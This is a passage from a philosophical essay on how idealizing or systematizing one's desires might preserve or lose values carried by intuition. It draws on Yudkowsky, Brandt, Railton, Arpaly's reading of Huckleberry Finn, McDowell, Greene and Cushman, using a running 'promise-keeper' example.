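- *Distance* measures how hard it would be to explain the result to the actual person. At a short distance, she would readily agree. At a medium distance, she would need long education and argument before it seemed obvious. At a long distance, she would find it incomprehensible.
- *Spread* measures how unpredictable the result is, for example because several different outcomes are likely.
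- *Muddle* measures self-contradiction. If Fred would reject a banana whenever he got one and complain whenever he didn't, his volition about bananas would be muddled.

Yudkowsky admits that these measures are makeshift, but they address a question that Brandt and Railton largely leave open: how much an idealized self can differ from the actual person and still speak for her. He thinks a helpful friend should stop at the point where the person would readily agree. For the AI, he at first suggested that distance and spread should weaken a recommendation to act much faster than a warning against acting. If people's remote future selves would probably treasure cheesecake for reasons nobody alive can understand, that might be a good reason not to destroy the world's cheesecakes, but a poor reason to make people fill their lives with them.

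A similar caution seems sensible for individuals. If the promise-keeper's idealized self would value something she cannot yet understand, she has some reason not to make it impossible, even if she has little reason to pursue it now.

Yudkowsky's proposal also responds to part of Dai's worry about values nobody has put into words. Suppose a person's values could be written as a sum of 245 components, *U*₁ + *U*₂ + … + *U*₂₄₅, and someone replaced them with ten stated principles that roughly copy the first ten components, *V*₁ to *V*₁₀. The shortfall would be

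Σ (*U*ᵢ − *V*ᵢ) for *i* = 1 to 10, plus Σ *U*ᵢ for *i* = 11 to 245.

Better wording could shrink the first sum but would not change the second. Yudkowsky does not think that human minds contain such a formula. He argues that any short list will omit most of what people care about, so he would start the extrapolation from the whole mind, including its emotions. The promise-keeper has to state her loyalty when she writes a rule, but with this approach she could idealize it without stating it first.

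Her loyalty could still disappear during the process. In the later *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, Yudkowsky includes greater self-knowledge and self-control among the improvements. He notes that this raises the question of which parts of the self should control the others, which is very close to the question Dai started with.

### A childhood home

Suppose the promise-keeper has inherited the house she grew up in. It is damp and far from her work, and someone has offered her a good price for it. She wants to keep it, but when friends ask why, she can only say that it is home.

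Under Brandt's procedure, she first sets aside the house's consequences, such as rental income, and finds that she still wants it. She then goes over the facts repeatedly, picturing the repairs, the long drive and the empty rooms. According to *Brandt's Instrumentalism*, the therapy works on associations from childhood, which people learn when two things occur together and a feeling about one spreads to the other. Her attachment may well have begun this way, if her parents were kind to her in the kitchen and her feelings about them spread to the room.

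After she has pictured the empty kitchen fifty times, it may no longer move her, and Brandt would then call her attachment irrational. But if she learned the attachment early and firmly enough, it will survive, and he will call it rational. Her brother might know the same facts and lose his attachment because he learned it less firmly. *Brandt's Instrumentalism* argues that the procedure separates psychologically healthy desires from unhealthy ones, not rational from irrational ones. It may not do even that in this case, since neither sibling is obviously unhealthy.

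Smith's procedure puts the attachment at risk at a different step, when she has learned the facts and has to fit it into a more unified set of desires. She might see it as part of a general desire to preserve places where people she loved have lived. That would give her a reason to keep the house, but also a reason to preserve her grandmother's flat, which she has never cared about. Alternatively, she might see it as part of a desire to remember her childhood, which she could satisfy by photographing every room and then selling the house. If she cannot find any general desire behind it, her wish to keep this one house will be unexplained, and Smith expects her to drop desires of that sort.

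Hills doubts that rationality requires this. Someone who likes greyhounds, poodles and Chihuahuas, each for its own sake, need not like dogs in general. A person who holds two contradictory beliefs has made a mistake, because both cannot be true. But someone with five dollars can want to give all of it to each of two charities, and it would not necessarily be better if she wanted to give to only one. If Hills is right, the promise-keeper can keep her attachment to the house without being less rational, as long as she has some way to decide when it conflicts with other things she wants.

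Even if her attachment survives this stage, it seems unlikely that everyone's idealized self would care about her house. Smith's 1994 theory allowed a way around this, because he thought the shared desires about non-moral matters would be variations on a desire to satisfy whatever desires one has. Everyone could then agree that she should keep the house because she wants it. But she cared about the house because it was home, and on this account its value comes from satisfying one of her desires, so she could keep it and still lose part of what she cared about.

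### How to present the facts

Velleman (1988), in *Brandt's Definition of "Good"*, objects that the way facts are presented can change what a person ends up wanting. In an example Velleman discusses, Brandt advises a Harvard professor with an offer from Los Angeles to ask which job he would prefer after cognitive psychotherapy. This helps only if the question has one answer. The promise-keeper could learn about her house from a surveyor's report or an old family film. Both could be accurate and vivid, but the report might make her want to sell, and the film might make her want to stay.

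Loeb (1995) also bases part of his case against Brandt and Railton on how the facts are presented. Sennett adds that vividness, repetition and good timing are not facts or logic, so it is unclear why Brandt allows them but excludes relaxation. Some of the therapies that inspired Brandt combine the facts with relaxation, and may not work without it.

A defender could reply that the idealized self should see the facts in every accurate form. This would remove the most obvious bias, but it would not settle how long she should spend on each or which she should see first. A better reply is to count only desires that she would have under any reasonable presentation. The alcoholic might want to be sober however anyone put the facts to him, whereas the promise-keeper's wishes about the house might have a large spread, in Yudkowsky's sense. The view would then give no definite answer about the house,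 which is a real weakness, since people most need guidance in cases like hers. Joe Carlsmith makes the broader criticism that there may be many possible idealized selves and no fact about which has authority.

### Lives that people have to live to understand

Rosati calls theories like Railton's "Ideal Advisor" accounts. Part of their appeal is that they seem to solve the problem of comparing very different lives. The advisor knows what each possible life would be like, so she can pick the best, or several that tie for best.

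Rosati and David Sobel object that no single self can make this comparison. To know what it is like to spend forty years in the village where she was born, the promise-keeper may need to become someone who cares about its quarrels and harvests. She may need to become someone who finds such things stifling to know what it is like to move every few years. An adviser who had both sets of concerns at once would not see either life as the person living it does, and one who had neither would miss what makes each life appealing. This is related to the problem of transformative experience, in which people cannot know what an experience is like until it has changed them.

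A defender might propose that the adviser live each life in turn and remember it. But someone who remembered decades of travel would not experience the village the way a person who had never left it would, and the order of the lives could affect her verdict. She could forget each life before starting the next, but she would eventually have to recover her memories to compare the lives, and the self that compared them would have its own tastes. Railton's stipulation that A+ has unlimited imagination might help, since such a being could perhaps understand an outlook without adopting it. This is hard to assess because we have no experience of such a being.

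A more modest defence is that the adviser does not have to rank every possible life. The promise-keeper has lived both in the house and away from it, so she understands some of what each offers. Her idealized self could correct her mistakes about damp and distance without knowing what it would be like to be a completely different person. The objection seems stronger against the claim that every person has a single best life than against using an imagined adviser for smaller choices.

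### When the facts do damage

Allan Gibbard objects that thinking vividly about facts can spoil a good disposition. A club treasurer, for example, might never have been tempted to steal, partly because she never dwells on what the money would buy. If she spent every evening for a year picturing in detail the holidays it could buy, she might start to want them more than she wanted to be honest. Her honesty would then fail Brandt's test, even though she had learned nothing that counts against it.

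Brandt could accept this result and say that the treasurer's honesty depended on not looking too closely. That might be true of some people's honesty, but it does not seem to show that they would be better off without it. Railton has a better reply, because his adviser does not have to recommend her own state of mind. The adviser can see what a year of picturing holidays does to people and advise the treasurer not to start.

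This works only if the adviser still cares about honesty. A+ also vividly knows what the money would buy, and if that knowledge has corrupted her, she may advise the treasurer to take the money. One could require idealization to leave good dispositions intact, but then one would need to know which dispositions were good before asking the idealized self.

Another possible safeguard in Yudkowsky's proposal is to extrapolate people only as they wish to be extrapolated. The treasurer could then exclude a process that she expected to corrupt her, and she probably would if someone described it to her in advance. But the result would again depend on her actual endorsement, which brings back the difficulties of explaining what gives that endorsement its authority.

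### Why idealize at all

David Enoch asks what justifies idealizing. Good light helps someone read a gas meter because the meter has a reading whether or not anyone can see it. If things were valuable regardless of what anyone wanted, better information and reasoning might help people see their value in the same way. But many defenders of idealization think that the idealized self's desires make things valuable, or at least good for the person, so they cannot justify idealizing by saying that it helps her discover what is already valuable. *Ideal Decisions* (2005) similarly asks whether something is good for me because my idealized self would choose it, or whether he would choose it because it is good for me.

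Railton started from the observation that people doubt their own desires when they think they know too little or have not reflected enough. Enoch asks whether someone who holds that desires determine what is good is entitled to take such doubts seriously. One reply is that people want things under some description, and may be wrong about what fits it. Fred wanted the box with the diamond, so by learning about the boxes he finds out which one he wanted. Idealizing him in this way respects the desire he already had, and doesn't require anything to be valuable independently of what he wants.

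I think this reply works for false beliefs about what a person is choosing, and perhaps for vividness, if vividness helps her grasp what she already believes.

It gives less support to the requirement that desires form a system, since a person can know exactly what she is choosing and still want unrelated things. It also does not explain why her desires should match everyone else's.

Railton can also appeal to the way people learn. If Lonnie repeatedly falls ill on his travels and feels better after clear drinks, he may come to want them without working out why. The facts that would lead his idealized self to recommend clear drinks also help explain how his actual desires change, so the recommendation is not just something a philosopher made up. *An Objection to Railton's Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value* (2025) replies that Railton's analysis either gives a person no reason to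 follow the recommendation or assumes the value it was supposed to explain.

We can easily trust what Lonnie learns because he wanted to feel better all along. The promise-keeper might also feel better a year after selling the house, but this could mean either that she had been wrong about what she wanted or that she had stopped caring about her home.

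## The view that intuitions hold values which reasoning cannot fully state

When friends ask the promise-keeper why she wants to keep a damp house, she can only say that it is home. Brandt would test her attachment against the facts, and Smith would ask whether it fits into a system of desires. Other philosophers think that her short answer may be as complete as she can make it, because intuitions can respond to things that matter but that nobody has put into words. On this view, someone who replaces her intuitions with stated principles loses whatever she could not state.

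Dai's original worry was that intuitions hold values which reasoning cannot fully state, and Watson's account left this worry unresolved. The best-known example in support of the view is Huckleberry Finn, whose feelings were far better than the judgements he could put into words.

### Huckleberry Finn's conscience

In Mark Twain's novel, Huck travels down the Mississippi on a raft with Jim, who is escaping from slavery. As they approach the place where Jim will be legally free, Huck begins to feel guilty. He learned his morals in rural Missouri, where people treat slaves as property, and he thinks he is helping to rob a woman who never harmed him. Then Jim says he will buy his children out of slavery, or steal them if he has to, and Huck is horrified. He decides to paddle ashore and report Jim, and at once feels happy and light. But as he sets off, Jim calls him the only friend he has, and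 Huck loses his resolve. When two men hunting runaways ask whether the man on the raft is black or white, Huck tells them the man is white.

Bennett (1974), in *The Conscience of Huckleberry Finn*, reads this as a conflict between sympathy and a bad morality, which sympathy wins. By sympathy he means any kind of fellow-feeling, such as pity or a reluctance to bring someone misfortune, as distinct from a judgement about what one ought to do. He notes that all of Huck's reasons favour turning Jim in. Jim's owner has done nothing to deserve losing him, and Huck knew that Jim was running away and could have told somebody. Against turning Jim in, Huck has only a sick feeling. He never considers the claims of friendship, and although Jim praises him for keeping his promise, promises to slaves probably don't count in Huck's morality.

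If someone had written down the values Huck could defend and given only those to another boy, that boy would have turned Jim in. Huck would have done the same if he had had more self-control. He concludes that he is too weak to be good, and decides to do whatever comes handiest from now on. Bennett thinks Huck overlooks another option, revising his principles in light of his sympathies.

Bennett's reading leaves it unclear whether Huck's feeling contains a value. An early reply, *Mr Bennett on Huckleberry Finn* (1975), interprets Bennett as holding that when sympathy overrides morality, irrationality also overrides reason, even if the outcome is good. On that view, Jim was simply lucky that Huck was soft-hearted.

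### Reasons that Huck could not state

In *Moral Worth*, Arpaly (2002) argues that Huck may have been responding to good reasons without knowing it. In cases like his, which she calls "inverse akrasia", a person does the right thing through akrasia, which is acting against one's own best judgement.

Arpaly thinks that a person deserves praise for a right action if he does it for the reasons that make it right, whether or not he recognizes them as moral reasons. Kant's grocer, who charges fair prices because a reputation for honesty is profitable, does the right thing but earns little credit. Intending to act morally is not enough either. Arpaly imagines an extremist called Ron who would like to kill Tamara, but refrains because he believes it is wrong to kill fellow Jews, though not other people. Ron wants to do the right thing and does it, but Tamara's ethnicity is not what makes killing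 her wrong.

She then describes two versions of Huck. In one, some primitive mechanism stops him from turning Jim in, like the tendency to favour animals with big eyes. This Huck does not act for a reason, and Arpaly thinks that Bennett sees him this way. In the other, Huck keeps noticing that Jim talks as he does, knows what he knows and shares his superstitions. He never thinks about any of this, but he increasingly treats Jim as a friend, and once is surprised to find himself apologizing to him. He cannot bring himself to turn Jim in largely because he has come to see him as a person. Arpaly thinks this Huck has noticed the fact that would justify believing he is doing right, which is that Jim is a person, but does not hold that belief, even secretly.

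Only the second version supports the view. Huck's reluctance reflects something he has learned about Jim that his principles leave out, so he would lose what he has learned if he brought his conduct into line with them. Arpaly sees the same pattern in a student who waves a copy of Ayn Rand's *Atlas Shrugged* and preaches selfishness but loses sleep helping his classmates.

Arpaly thinks some feelings reflect only shallow concern. Joseph Goebbels, the Nazi propaganda minister, had frequent bouts of compassion for the regime's victims, which he blamed on fatigue and stress. Arpaly imagines that one evening he is too tired to resist and lets a Jewish acquaintance leave Germany. Even if he acts for the same reasons as Huck, his compassion seems shallow, because he usually overcomes it easily. She suggests three modestly reliable signs of how much someone cares about a thing: the emotions it arouses,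 how readily they notice it, and how much it takes to stop them from acting for its sake. A person can show all three without endorsing the concern. Lisa may care deeply about Todd while believing that she shouldn't, or without realizing that she does.

The promise-keeper could use these signs to look for values that she cannot state. If she is quick to notice when something would hurt an absent friend, and it takes a lot to make her break her word, she probably cares about loyalty, whatever she says about it. However, Frankfurt's unwilling addict shows the same signs of caring about his drug. Arpaly can reply that she is only explaining when people deserve moral praise, and that nobody deserves it for craving a drug. But this reply relies on knowing which concerns are good, and the promise-keeper is still trying to work that out.

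Philosophers disagree about how much credit Huck deserves. Sliwa (2016), in *Moral worth and moral knowledge*, holds that an action has moral worth only if the person knows it is right and is moved by a concern to do what is right. James Montmarquet denies that Huck is praiseworthy, because he lacks the belief that he should help Jim. *Huck Finn, Moral Reasons and Sympathy* (2012) defends Huck against Montmarquet, arguing that many everyday moral responses to other people do not depend on such beliefs. *Neoptolemus and Huck Finn Reconsidered* (2024) questions whether Huck is a case of inverse akrasia at all. Whether Huck deserves praise matters little to the question of transfer, because he could lose his concern for Jim either way.

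The more important question is which of Arpaly's two versions is true, and Twain's novel can't settle it. Because Huck is fictional, he can show what an unstated value would be like, but not how many real people have one.

Arpaly makes a parallel claim about rationality. In a passage from her book *Unprincipled Virtue*, quoted in the blog post *Rational Akrasia* (2009), she argues that a person is sometimes more rational for acting against her best judgement, because the judgement may be much more irrational than the lapse. On this view, putting explicit reasoning in charge does not always make someone more rational. Some philosophers go further and hold something close to the view that a person's real values lie in what she cares about without endorsing, which would answer Dai's question about where those values are. *Inverse enkrasia and the real self* discusses these philosophers and concludes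 that they should stop talking about real selves altogether.

### What a set of rules leaves out

Huck might have been able to state his reasons if he had been better at abstract thought. In *Virtue and Reason*, McDowell (1979) argues that even a thoughtful adult could not reduce her moral outlook to rules. His example is a kind person who reliably sees when a situation calls for kindness and acts for that reason. McDowell compares this ability to perception and contrasts it with blind instinct, such as that of a lioness defending her cubs. The kind person may be able to describe what he does only as "the thing to do".

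The rule "avoid upsetting people" could not replace this ability. Sometimes one person will be upset unless another gives up something she has a right to, and the kind person has to see that the right matters more. He therefore needs to be sensitive to fairness as well as to feelings, and other situations will involve other virtues. McDowell concludes that the apparently separate virtues are a single complex sensitivity. He says that however subtle a code is, applying it mechanically will sometimes seem wrong to the person who wrote it, even if she has not changed her mind. The promise-keeper's rule about trust failed in this way in the case of the ashes.

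She could amend the rule, but McDowell thinks that expecting enough amendments to capture everything rests on a mistaken picture of what it is to follow a rule. He takes up Wittgenstein's example of a man who is told to keep adding 2. The man does so correctly up to 1000, then writes 1004 and 1008, and insists that he is going on as before. Nothing he had written up to then ruled this out. People are rightly confident that others won't do this, but McDowell argues that their confidence rests on a shared sense of what is similar to what, not on detecting a formula that runs mechanically in other people's heads. If even arithmetic depends on this shared sense, then a person who judges a case without a formula is no less rational than one who applies a formula. McDowell would therefore object to calling the kind person's sensitivity a "less rational" part of his mind, although it guides him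 without stated principles.

Stated principles can also change how a person arrives at the right action. McDowell describes someone who misses a pleasant party to comfort a friend in trouble. Several facts could have moved him, but the one he sees as important reveals his outlook on life. In some cases, a consideration that would normally count has no weight. A courageous person at his post does not, for the moment, see the danger as a reason to leave, so he does not weigh it against his reasons for staying. The trust rule does not allow for this, because the promise-keeper can apply it only by weighing one consideration against another. McDowell adds that an act is not a genuine expression of kindness if the person needed a further incentive, such as a good reputation, and the trust rule offers the promise-keeper a very similar incentive.

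Bernard Williams made a related point about a husband who can save either his wife or a stranger. If the husband reasons that she is his wife and that morality permits a man in his position to save his wife, he has "one thought too many". She might have hoped that the first thought would be enough. Similarly, a rule can give the right answer in every case and still lose the value. The wishes rule requires the promise-keeper to go to the lake, but if she goes only because the rule requires it, she is not acting quite as a friend would.

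A defender of principles could say that love should be her reason for going, and that she should rely on the rule only on days when she feels nothing. That seems sensible, but it keeps the old intuition alongside the rule instead of replacing it.

Wu, in *Attunement and Reason*, argues that many claims about moral perception are better understood as claims about attention, and describes attunement as a readiness to attend to something. This suggests one way adopting a code could do damage. Someone who gets used to checking a list of relevant features may become less ready to notice anything not on it.

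McDowell's argument has a serious limit, because he starts with a person whose sensitivity is already good. Huck's neighbours also shared a sense of which acts were alike, and to them helping a slave escape was like theft. McDowell allows that someone who has run out of arguments in a hard case may be left asking "But don't you see?", and a slave-owner could ask that too. If someone has a sensitivity worth keeping, McDowell's argument gives her good reason to expect that a code will leave part of it out, but it does not help her find out whether her sensitivity is worth keeping.

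### Intuitions as the product of learning

One reason to trust an intuition is that it came from experience. Railton, who proposed the informed adviser, also defends intuition for this reason. *The affective dog and its rational tale* (Railton, 2014) cites evidence that emotion is a flexible learning system, and rejects the picture of it as a set of buttons that produce quick, automatic responses.

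Greene's sympathetic reply, *The rat-a-gorical imperative* (2017), retells Railton's story of a lawyer defending a client in a murder trial. Her evidence is very strong, but she senses that she is losing the jury. She feels that she should drop her detached, meticulous style and speak from the heart, and when she does, she wins. Her feeling reflects years of experience that she could not have summarized. She also thinks about it before acting on it, so trusting an intuition need not mean acting on impulse.

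Railton applies the same idea to a story from the psychologist Jonathan Haidt's research. An adult brother and sister have sex once, using several forms of birth control, and become closer as a result. People usually condemn them, and keep doing so even when they cannot give a coherent justification, which Haidt calls "moral dumbfounding". Railton replies that the siblings took a reckless risk with their relationship, even though it turned out well. People who condemn them may be responding to that risk, and so have a reason for their verdict, without being able to say what it is.

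Railton's example is a good reply to the view that a person who cannot give a reason does not have one. But Railton stated the reason in a sentence, so the example shows only that intuitions can reflect reasons people have not yet stated. McDowell makes the stronger claim that some of what intuitions respond to can never be fully stated. Even the weaker claim makes Dai's upgrade risky, because a person who changes how she makes decisions can carry over only what she has stated by then.

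### Two ways to lose a value

People can lose a value in this way without rejecting it. The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen calls it "value capture" when a simple measure displaces a rich value. Suppose the academic who spends hours on bad drafts works in a department that starts to publish students' ratings of their teachers. At first, she treats her score as a rough sign of whether she is helping anyone. A few years later, she feels proud when it rises and anxious when it falls, and she has stopped spending hours on one student's draft because it barely affects the average. She never decided that ratings mattered more than students, but her score was easier to track and compare than her own sense of how each student was doing. A procedure that needs a ranking of outcomes makes this substitution tempting, because numbers are already ordered.

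Richard Ngo's *Value systematization* describes a different process, in which someone comes to treat earlier values as examples or special cases of a simpler and broader one. He compares this to physicists coming to see Newtonian mechanics as a special case of general relativity. In his clearest example, utilitarians start with much the same moral intuitions as everyone else but come to care mainly about maximizing welfare. This gives them clear answers where their earlier values gave none, but they also have to accept some conclusions that most people find repugnant.

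Systematizing values is riskier than systematizing beliefs, as the comparison with physics also shows. According to Ngo, people who systematize their beliefs trade simplicity against fit with the data, whereas people who systematize their values trade it against keeping the values they already have, which he calls conservatism. If an observation doesn't fit a physicist's elegant theory, she still has the observation as evidence against it. But when an elegant principle clashes with one of a person's old values, her only evidence against the principle is the value itself, which she has already begun to see as a special case of something else. She may experience losing that value as an insight. If Smith is right that rationality requires unified desires, she may even feel obliged to give it up.

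Ngo's main subject is AI systems, and he describes a further step one might take. If it combines all but one of its values into a single broad value, the remaining one will seem disproportionately complicated, and dropping it will make the system's values much simpler overall. The promise-keeper could do the same by bringing her honesty, generosity and fairness under a general concern for other people's welfare. Her loyalty to a dead man would not fit, because he no longer has any welfare to promote, and she might start to see it as a needless complication.

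Systematization is not always a loss. Ngo's other examples include people who extend their concern for those around them to a much wider circle, and they would probably say they now understand better what they cared about from the start. The urge to systematize seems strongest in morality, and Ngo notes that people rarely feel it about their tastes in food.

### The dispute under Dai's post

One commenter on *Two More Decision Theory Problems for Humans* went further than Dai, saying that it is almost always a serious mistake to assume that this part of the mind contains all of a person's real values, and that people in the commenter's own circles commonly lose important values this way. Another commenter asked for an example. Someone later gave Sam Bankman-Fried as an example, the cryptocurrency entrepreneur and donor to effective altruist causes whom a jury convicted of fraud in 2023.

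The reply gives no argument. The commenter presumably meant that Bankman-Fried had reasoned his way out of ordinary honesty, but this reading of him is not evidence that consequentialism destroys values. To support that claim, one would need to know that he once had scruples about deceiving people and that consequentialist reasoning removed them. He might never have had them, or he might have had them and ignored them.

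Another commenter thought it was easy to find people who do consequentialism badly, for example by considering only short-term or easily observed consequences. They suspected that the original claim was stronger than this, but did not know how to make it precise. If people lose values because they calculate carelessly, they can fix the problem by calculating better, but that will not be enough if McDowell is right, since their calculations never included some of what they care about.

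Another participant felt that consequentialism was unsafe if it ranked only states of the world but fairly safe if it ranked whole histories, and asked what value the second kind could fail to capture. A ranking of histories can take account of how things came about. It could place a history in which the promise-keeper scatters the ashes herself above one in which the wind carries them to the same lake. A complete ranking might leave nothing out, but she would have to construct hers from what she can state, so it could still omit values she cannot state.

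One commenter recalled reading that grief takes time because people have to grieve separately for each place or situation that was important to their memory of the person who died, and suggested that reasoning might need the same mechanism. If values are attached to particular situations, a person could not move them all at once by adopting a principle and would have to revisit the situations one by one.

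### Intuitions that carry prejudice

Huck's story makes intuition look good partly because its readers already know that slavery is wrong. Greene agrees with Railton that learned intuitions can be intelligent, but thinks people give their moral intuitions far too much credit. He thinks good intuitions require experience of a representative range of cases and feedback that reflects the values people actually hold. For example, someone who learned to fish in the Caribbean may do well in the Mediterranean but badly on the ice in Manitoba. Even in familiar waters, she needs an instructor who knows which fish are worth catching, because his feedback shapes what she learns to catch.

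Greene expects moral intuitions to work fairly well in everyday life within a group. He trusts them less in unusual cases and in disputes between groups, where each side's upbringing may reinforce its own position. Across many cultures, people judge that it is worse to save five people from a runaway trolley by pushing a man off a footbridge than by flipping a switch that diverts the trolley onto one person. Pushing people off bridges almost always does nothing but harm, so it makes sense that people have learned to feel horror at it. Greene argues that they feel the same horror in a story where pushing saves lives, and that they can overrule it but not make it disappear. Very few people can give a coherent reason for treating the two cases differently. Greene takes this as a sign that the intuition responds to the wrong features of the case, but someone who accepts Railton's account of the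 siblings could suspect an unstated reason here too.

Evolution is another possible source of error. Greene says that he, Peter Singer and others have argued that genetic influences may bias moral intuitions. Instincts that helped our ancestors spread their genes may be morally bad, for example if they favour one's own group. Greene now gives learning a larger role than he used to, but doubts that this does much to vindicate the intuitions. *Moral Learning, Rationality, and the Unreliability of Affect* draws a similar conclusion from Railton's evidence. Even if a sophisticated process produced an intuition, philosophers who rely on it must still give some reason to trust it.

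By Greene's standard, the promise-keeper should trust her loyalty about lunches and loans, where she has had years of practice, more than her feeling about the ashes. She learned loyalty from living friends, who could be pleased or hurt by what she did. Unfortunately, the ashes are the case where her two rules give different answers. Greene's standard is also hard to apply when her values are in doubt. He can call her feeling unreliable if her real concern is for people who can be affected, but the feeling is accurate if she cares about being loyal to the dead. She cannot work out which is true from how she learned the feeling.

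Explicit principles can also carry prejudice. According to Murray (2017), in *Hijacking Reason*, most people recommend white applicants for college more often than black applicants, and tend to give more weight to whichever qualification the white applicant has. If he has better grades and the black applicant has better test scores, they say that grades matter more in general. If the scores are reversed, they say that test scores do. Someone who wrote down either principle would preserve her bias in a form that looks neutral. Murray also argues that some implicit attitudes are themselves a way of valuing things. People can associate themselves with something so closely that they become emotionally vulnerable to how it fares. If he is right, discarding every attitude that works outside awareness would remove some values along with the biases.

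Bennett's other examples show that a person can learn little from the experience of conflict itself. Heinrich Himmler, who ran the Nazi concentration camps, told a group of SS generals that their glory was to have carried out mass murder and remained decent. Bennett takes him to mean that it was weak to stifle one's sympathies and stronger to keep them and act against them. Himmler suffered from nausea and stomach convulsions, which his physician attributed to this inner division. Like Huck, he saw his pity as a temptation to neglect his duty, but he resisted it where Huck gave in. Both had terrible principles. But a mother whose sick child clings to her and screams at the sight of the doctor may also feel sympathy pulling her away from her duty, and she would be right to hand the child over.

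Bennett therefore refuses to give his sympathies "a blank cheque". He thinks principles help people act well when they are too angry or depressed to feel sympathy, and that strong sympathies can force people to give up bad principles. Wilfred Owen, for example, entered the First World War as an enthusiastic soldier, but his experiences there made him almost a pacifist. Yet Bennett thinks someone fighting for the Allies in the Second World War would have been right not to let its horrors push him towards pacifism.

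People can correct their principles in this way only while they still have the sympathies. The theologian Jonathan Edwards believed sinners deserve eternal torment and that the saints in heaven will rejoice to see it. He seems to have felt little of the pity that could have made him doubt this. Arpaly concedes that Huck would be a better person with better convictions, and observes that someone who cannot tell his virtues from his vices is likely to try to make himself worse. Huck thought his trouble was a weak will. If he had managed to strengthen it, he would have told the two men the truth.

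## The view that reasoning can learn values from habit, emotion and instinct

Bennett thought Huck failed to see that he could resolve his conflict by revising his principles in light of his sympathies. On a more hopeful view, people do something like this routinely. They notice what they did or felt without reasoning, work out what would have made it sensible, and use that in their later reasoning. If this is right, a person who becomes more rational can learn from her old reactions rather than having to either obey or discard them.

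### From an action to a desire

In *Rationalization is rational* (2020), the psychologist Fiery Cushman describes rationalization as acting first and then making up the beliefs and desires that would have made the action rational. For example, someone might shoot a man and then conclude that the man must have been dangerous, whereas someone who was reasoning would have judged the danger before shooting. People often come to believe the stories they make up, and Cushman asks why natural selection would have favoured this.

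His answer begins with an infant who crawls to the edge of a drop and pulls back by instinct alone. The infant then constructs a belief or desire that would have made it rational to pull back, such as the belief that heights are dangerous or the desire to avoid them. She adopts this belief or desire and can reason from it when she later comes to a staircase or a balcony.

On this account, the infant's explanation of why she pulled back is false, because she had no such fear, belief or desire beforehand, even unconsciously. Cushman calls it a "useful fiction", useful because drops really are dangerous, which is why natural selection gave infants the instinct. He contrasts this with Daryl Bem's theory of self-perception, in which people work out their own attitudes by watching what they do, as they would a stranger's. On Bem's theory, only their picture of their attitudes changes. Cushman replies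 that after people choose one object over another, they not only rate it higher but also choose it more often later, which suggests that they really do want it more.

People can learn from social norms in the same way. In Fiji, a taboo forbids pregnant and nursing women to eat certain seafood, most of which is toxic and especially risky for infants. Cushman thinks that most mothers obey only because it is the norm. A mother who explains her behaviour by supposing that the food is dangerous will usually be right, and she can then conclude that she shouldn't feed it to a sick relative. She will sometimes be wrong, because the taboo also covers a few harmless species.

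It is harder to see what reasoning could learn from habits, because a person's habits and her reasoning draw on the same rewards. If she eats cake out of habit, she presumably already knows that she likes cake. Cushman answers that habit and planning differ in how they estimate the value of the steps that lead to a reward. Habit learning strengthens whatever actions came before a reward, whereas planning involves predicting which actions will lead to one. A tennis player who habitually runs to the net after serving might explain this habit to herself and so acquire a new aim, to volley while her opponent is off balance.

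The tennis player has gained a better means of winning points but no new end, and Dai's upgrader worries mainly about losing ends. Cushman thinks that rationalization can supply ends too, and that reasoning needs this help because it cannot question or improve its own goals. But by improvement he means an increase in biological fitness, and he leaves philosophers to decide whether that is the kind of improvement they want. The master in Dai's toy model might instil in the slave a desire that increases fitness, and the slave might disown it on learning where it came from.

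The theory therefore gives less support to faithful transfer than it first seems. The infant did not care about avoiding heights before she explained her behaviour, so she gained a new value rather than keeping an old one. The promise-keeper may differ, because her loyalty comes with strong feelings. In a commentary on the article, Railton extends Cushman's theory to such feelings, saying that people also draw conclusions from emotions they have not acted on.

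### Choosing among explanations

Any action has many possible explanations. Someone who recoils from a snake, knowing nothing about snakes, could conclude that they bite or that they shoot crossbows. Cushman says that a rational mind would weigh the candidates by Bayes' rule:

P(*d*, *b* | *a*) ∝ P(*a* | *d*, *b*) × P(*d*, *b*)

Here *a* is the action, *d* the desires and *b* the beliefs. The left side is the probability of those desires and beliefs given the action. It is proportional to the probability that someone with them would act that way, multiplied by how plausible they were beforehand. Cushman claims only that simpler processes may approximate this calculation, not that people carry it out.

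Suppose the promise-keeper finds herself driving to the lake with the ashes, without having decided to, and asks what would make the trip worth making. To use invented numbers, she gives a probability of 0.7 to a desire for a good reputation and 0.3 to a desire to do what her friends would have wanted. She thinks someone who cared only about reputation would have a 0.1 probability of making this secret trip, and someone who cared about her friends' wishes would have a 0.8 probability. Multiplying the two probabilities for each desire gives 0.07 and 0.24, so the probability of the desire to honour her friends' wishes rises to 0.24 / 0.31, or about 0.77. On Cushman's theory, she need not have had this desire all along. She can infer which desire makes the best sense of what she did, then adopt it and use it in other cases.

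The promise-keeper would reach a different conclusion if she thought she was making a mistake. Cushman expects people to learn little from an action they can easily explain as a mistake. Someone who jumps away from a rubber snake, for example, need not decide that rubber snakes are dangerous. Cushman leaves open how to formalize this, and that gap is serious for the promise-keeper. She learned loyalty from friends who were alive, so by Greene's standard her loyalty to a dead man might be a misfire too.

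### Moving information in both directions

Rationalization is one example of what Cushman calls representational exchange, the movement of information between the processes that guide behaviour, such as reasoning, habit, instinct and social norms. This exchange is worthwhile because each process has its own drawbacks. For example, most people know the answer to 25 + 25 from memory but have to work out 26 + 52. Remembering an answer is quicker and easier than adding, but addition works for any sum. Similarly, habit is faster than planning but less flexible, because planning can handle situations that a person has never met.

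Information can also move from reasoning to habit. An Olympic skier walks the course and then rehearses it in her hotel room because she will have no time to plan at nearly 80 miles an hour. Someone who follows a norm to get along with others may come to value what it prescribes. Cushman also counts reflective equilibrium as an exchange, because information moves both ways between intuitions and principles. These exchanges make Dai's upgrade look less like a single, irreversible replacement. The promise-keeper could write a rule, practise it until it became a habit, notice where it felt wrong, and revise it.

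When a habit and a plan conflict, she still has to decide which one to correct. Cushman set this problem aside in his article, but in his reply to commentators he proposes that whichever process is more likely to recommend the right action should guide behaviour and inform the other. That is good advice for the skier, who can check her time at the bottom of the slope. The promise-keeper has no such measure, so she can't tell which process to trust about the ashes without already knowing something about what she values.

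### Self-deception, predictability and small effects

Several commentators objected that when people rationalize, they are mostly deceiving themselves or others. Jason D'Cruz, a philosopher, describes a scientist who ignores her colleagues' criticism and tells herself that they cannot understand her original ideas. If she believes this, she may persist even when her career is at stake. Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier think that people rationalize mainly to protect their reputations. They cite evidence that people feel less need to rationalize what they have done in private. In another study they cite, people in Hong Kong became more likely to choose compromise options when they had to justify their choices, while people in the United States became less likely to. Both changes brought people's choices closer to local values.

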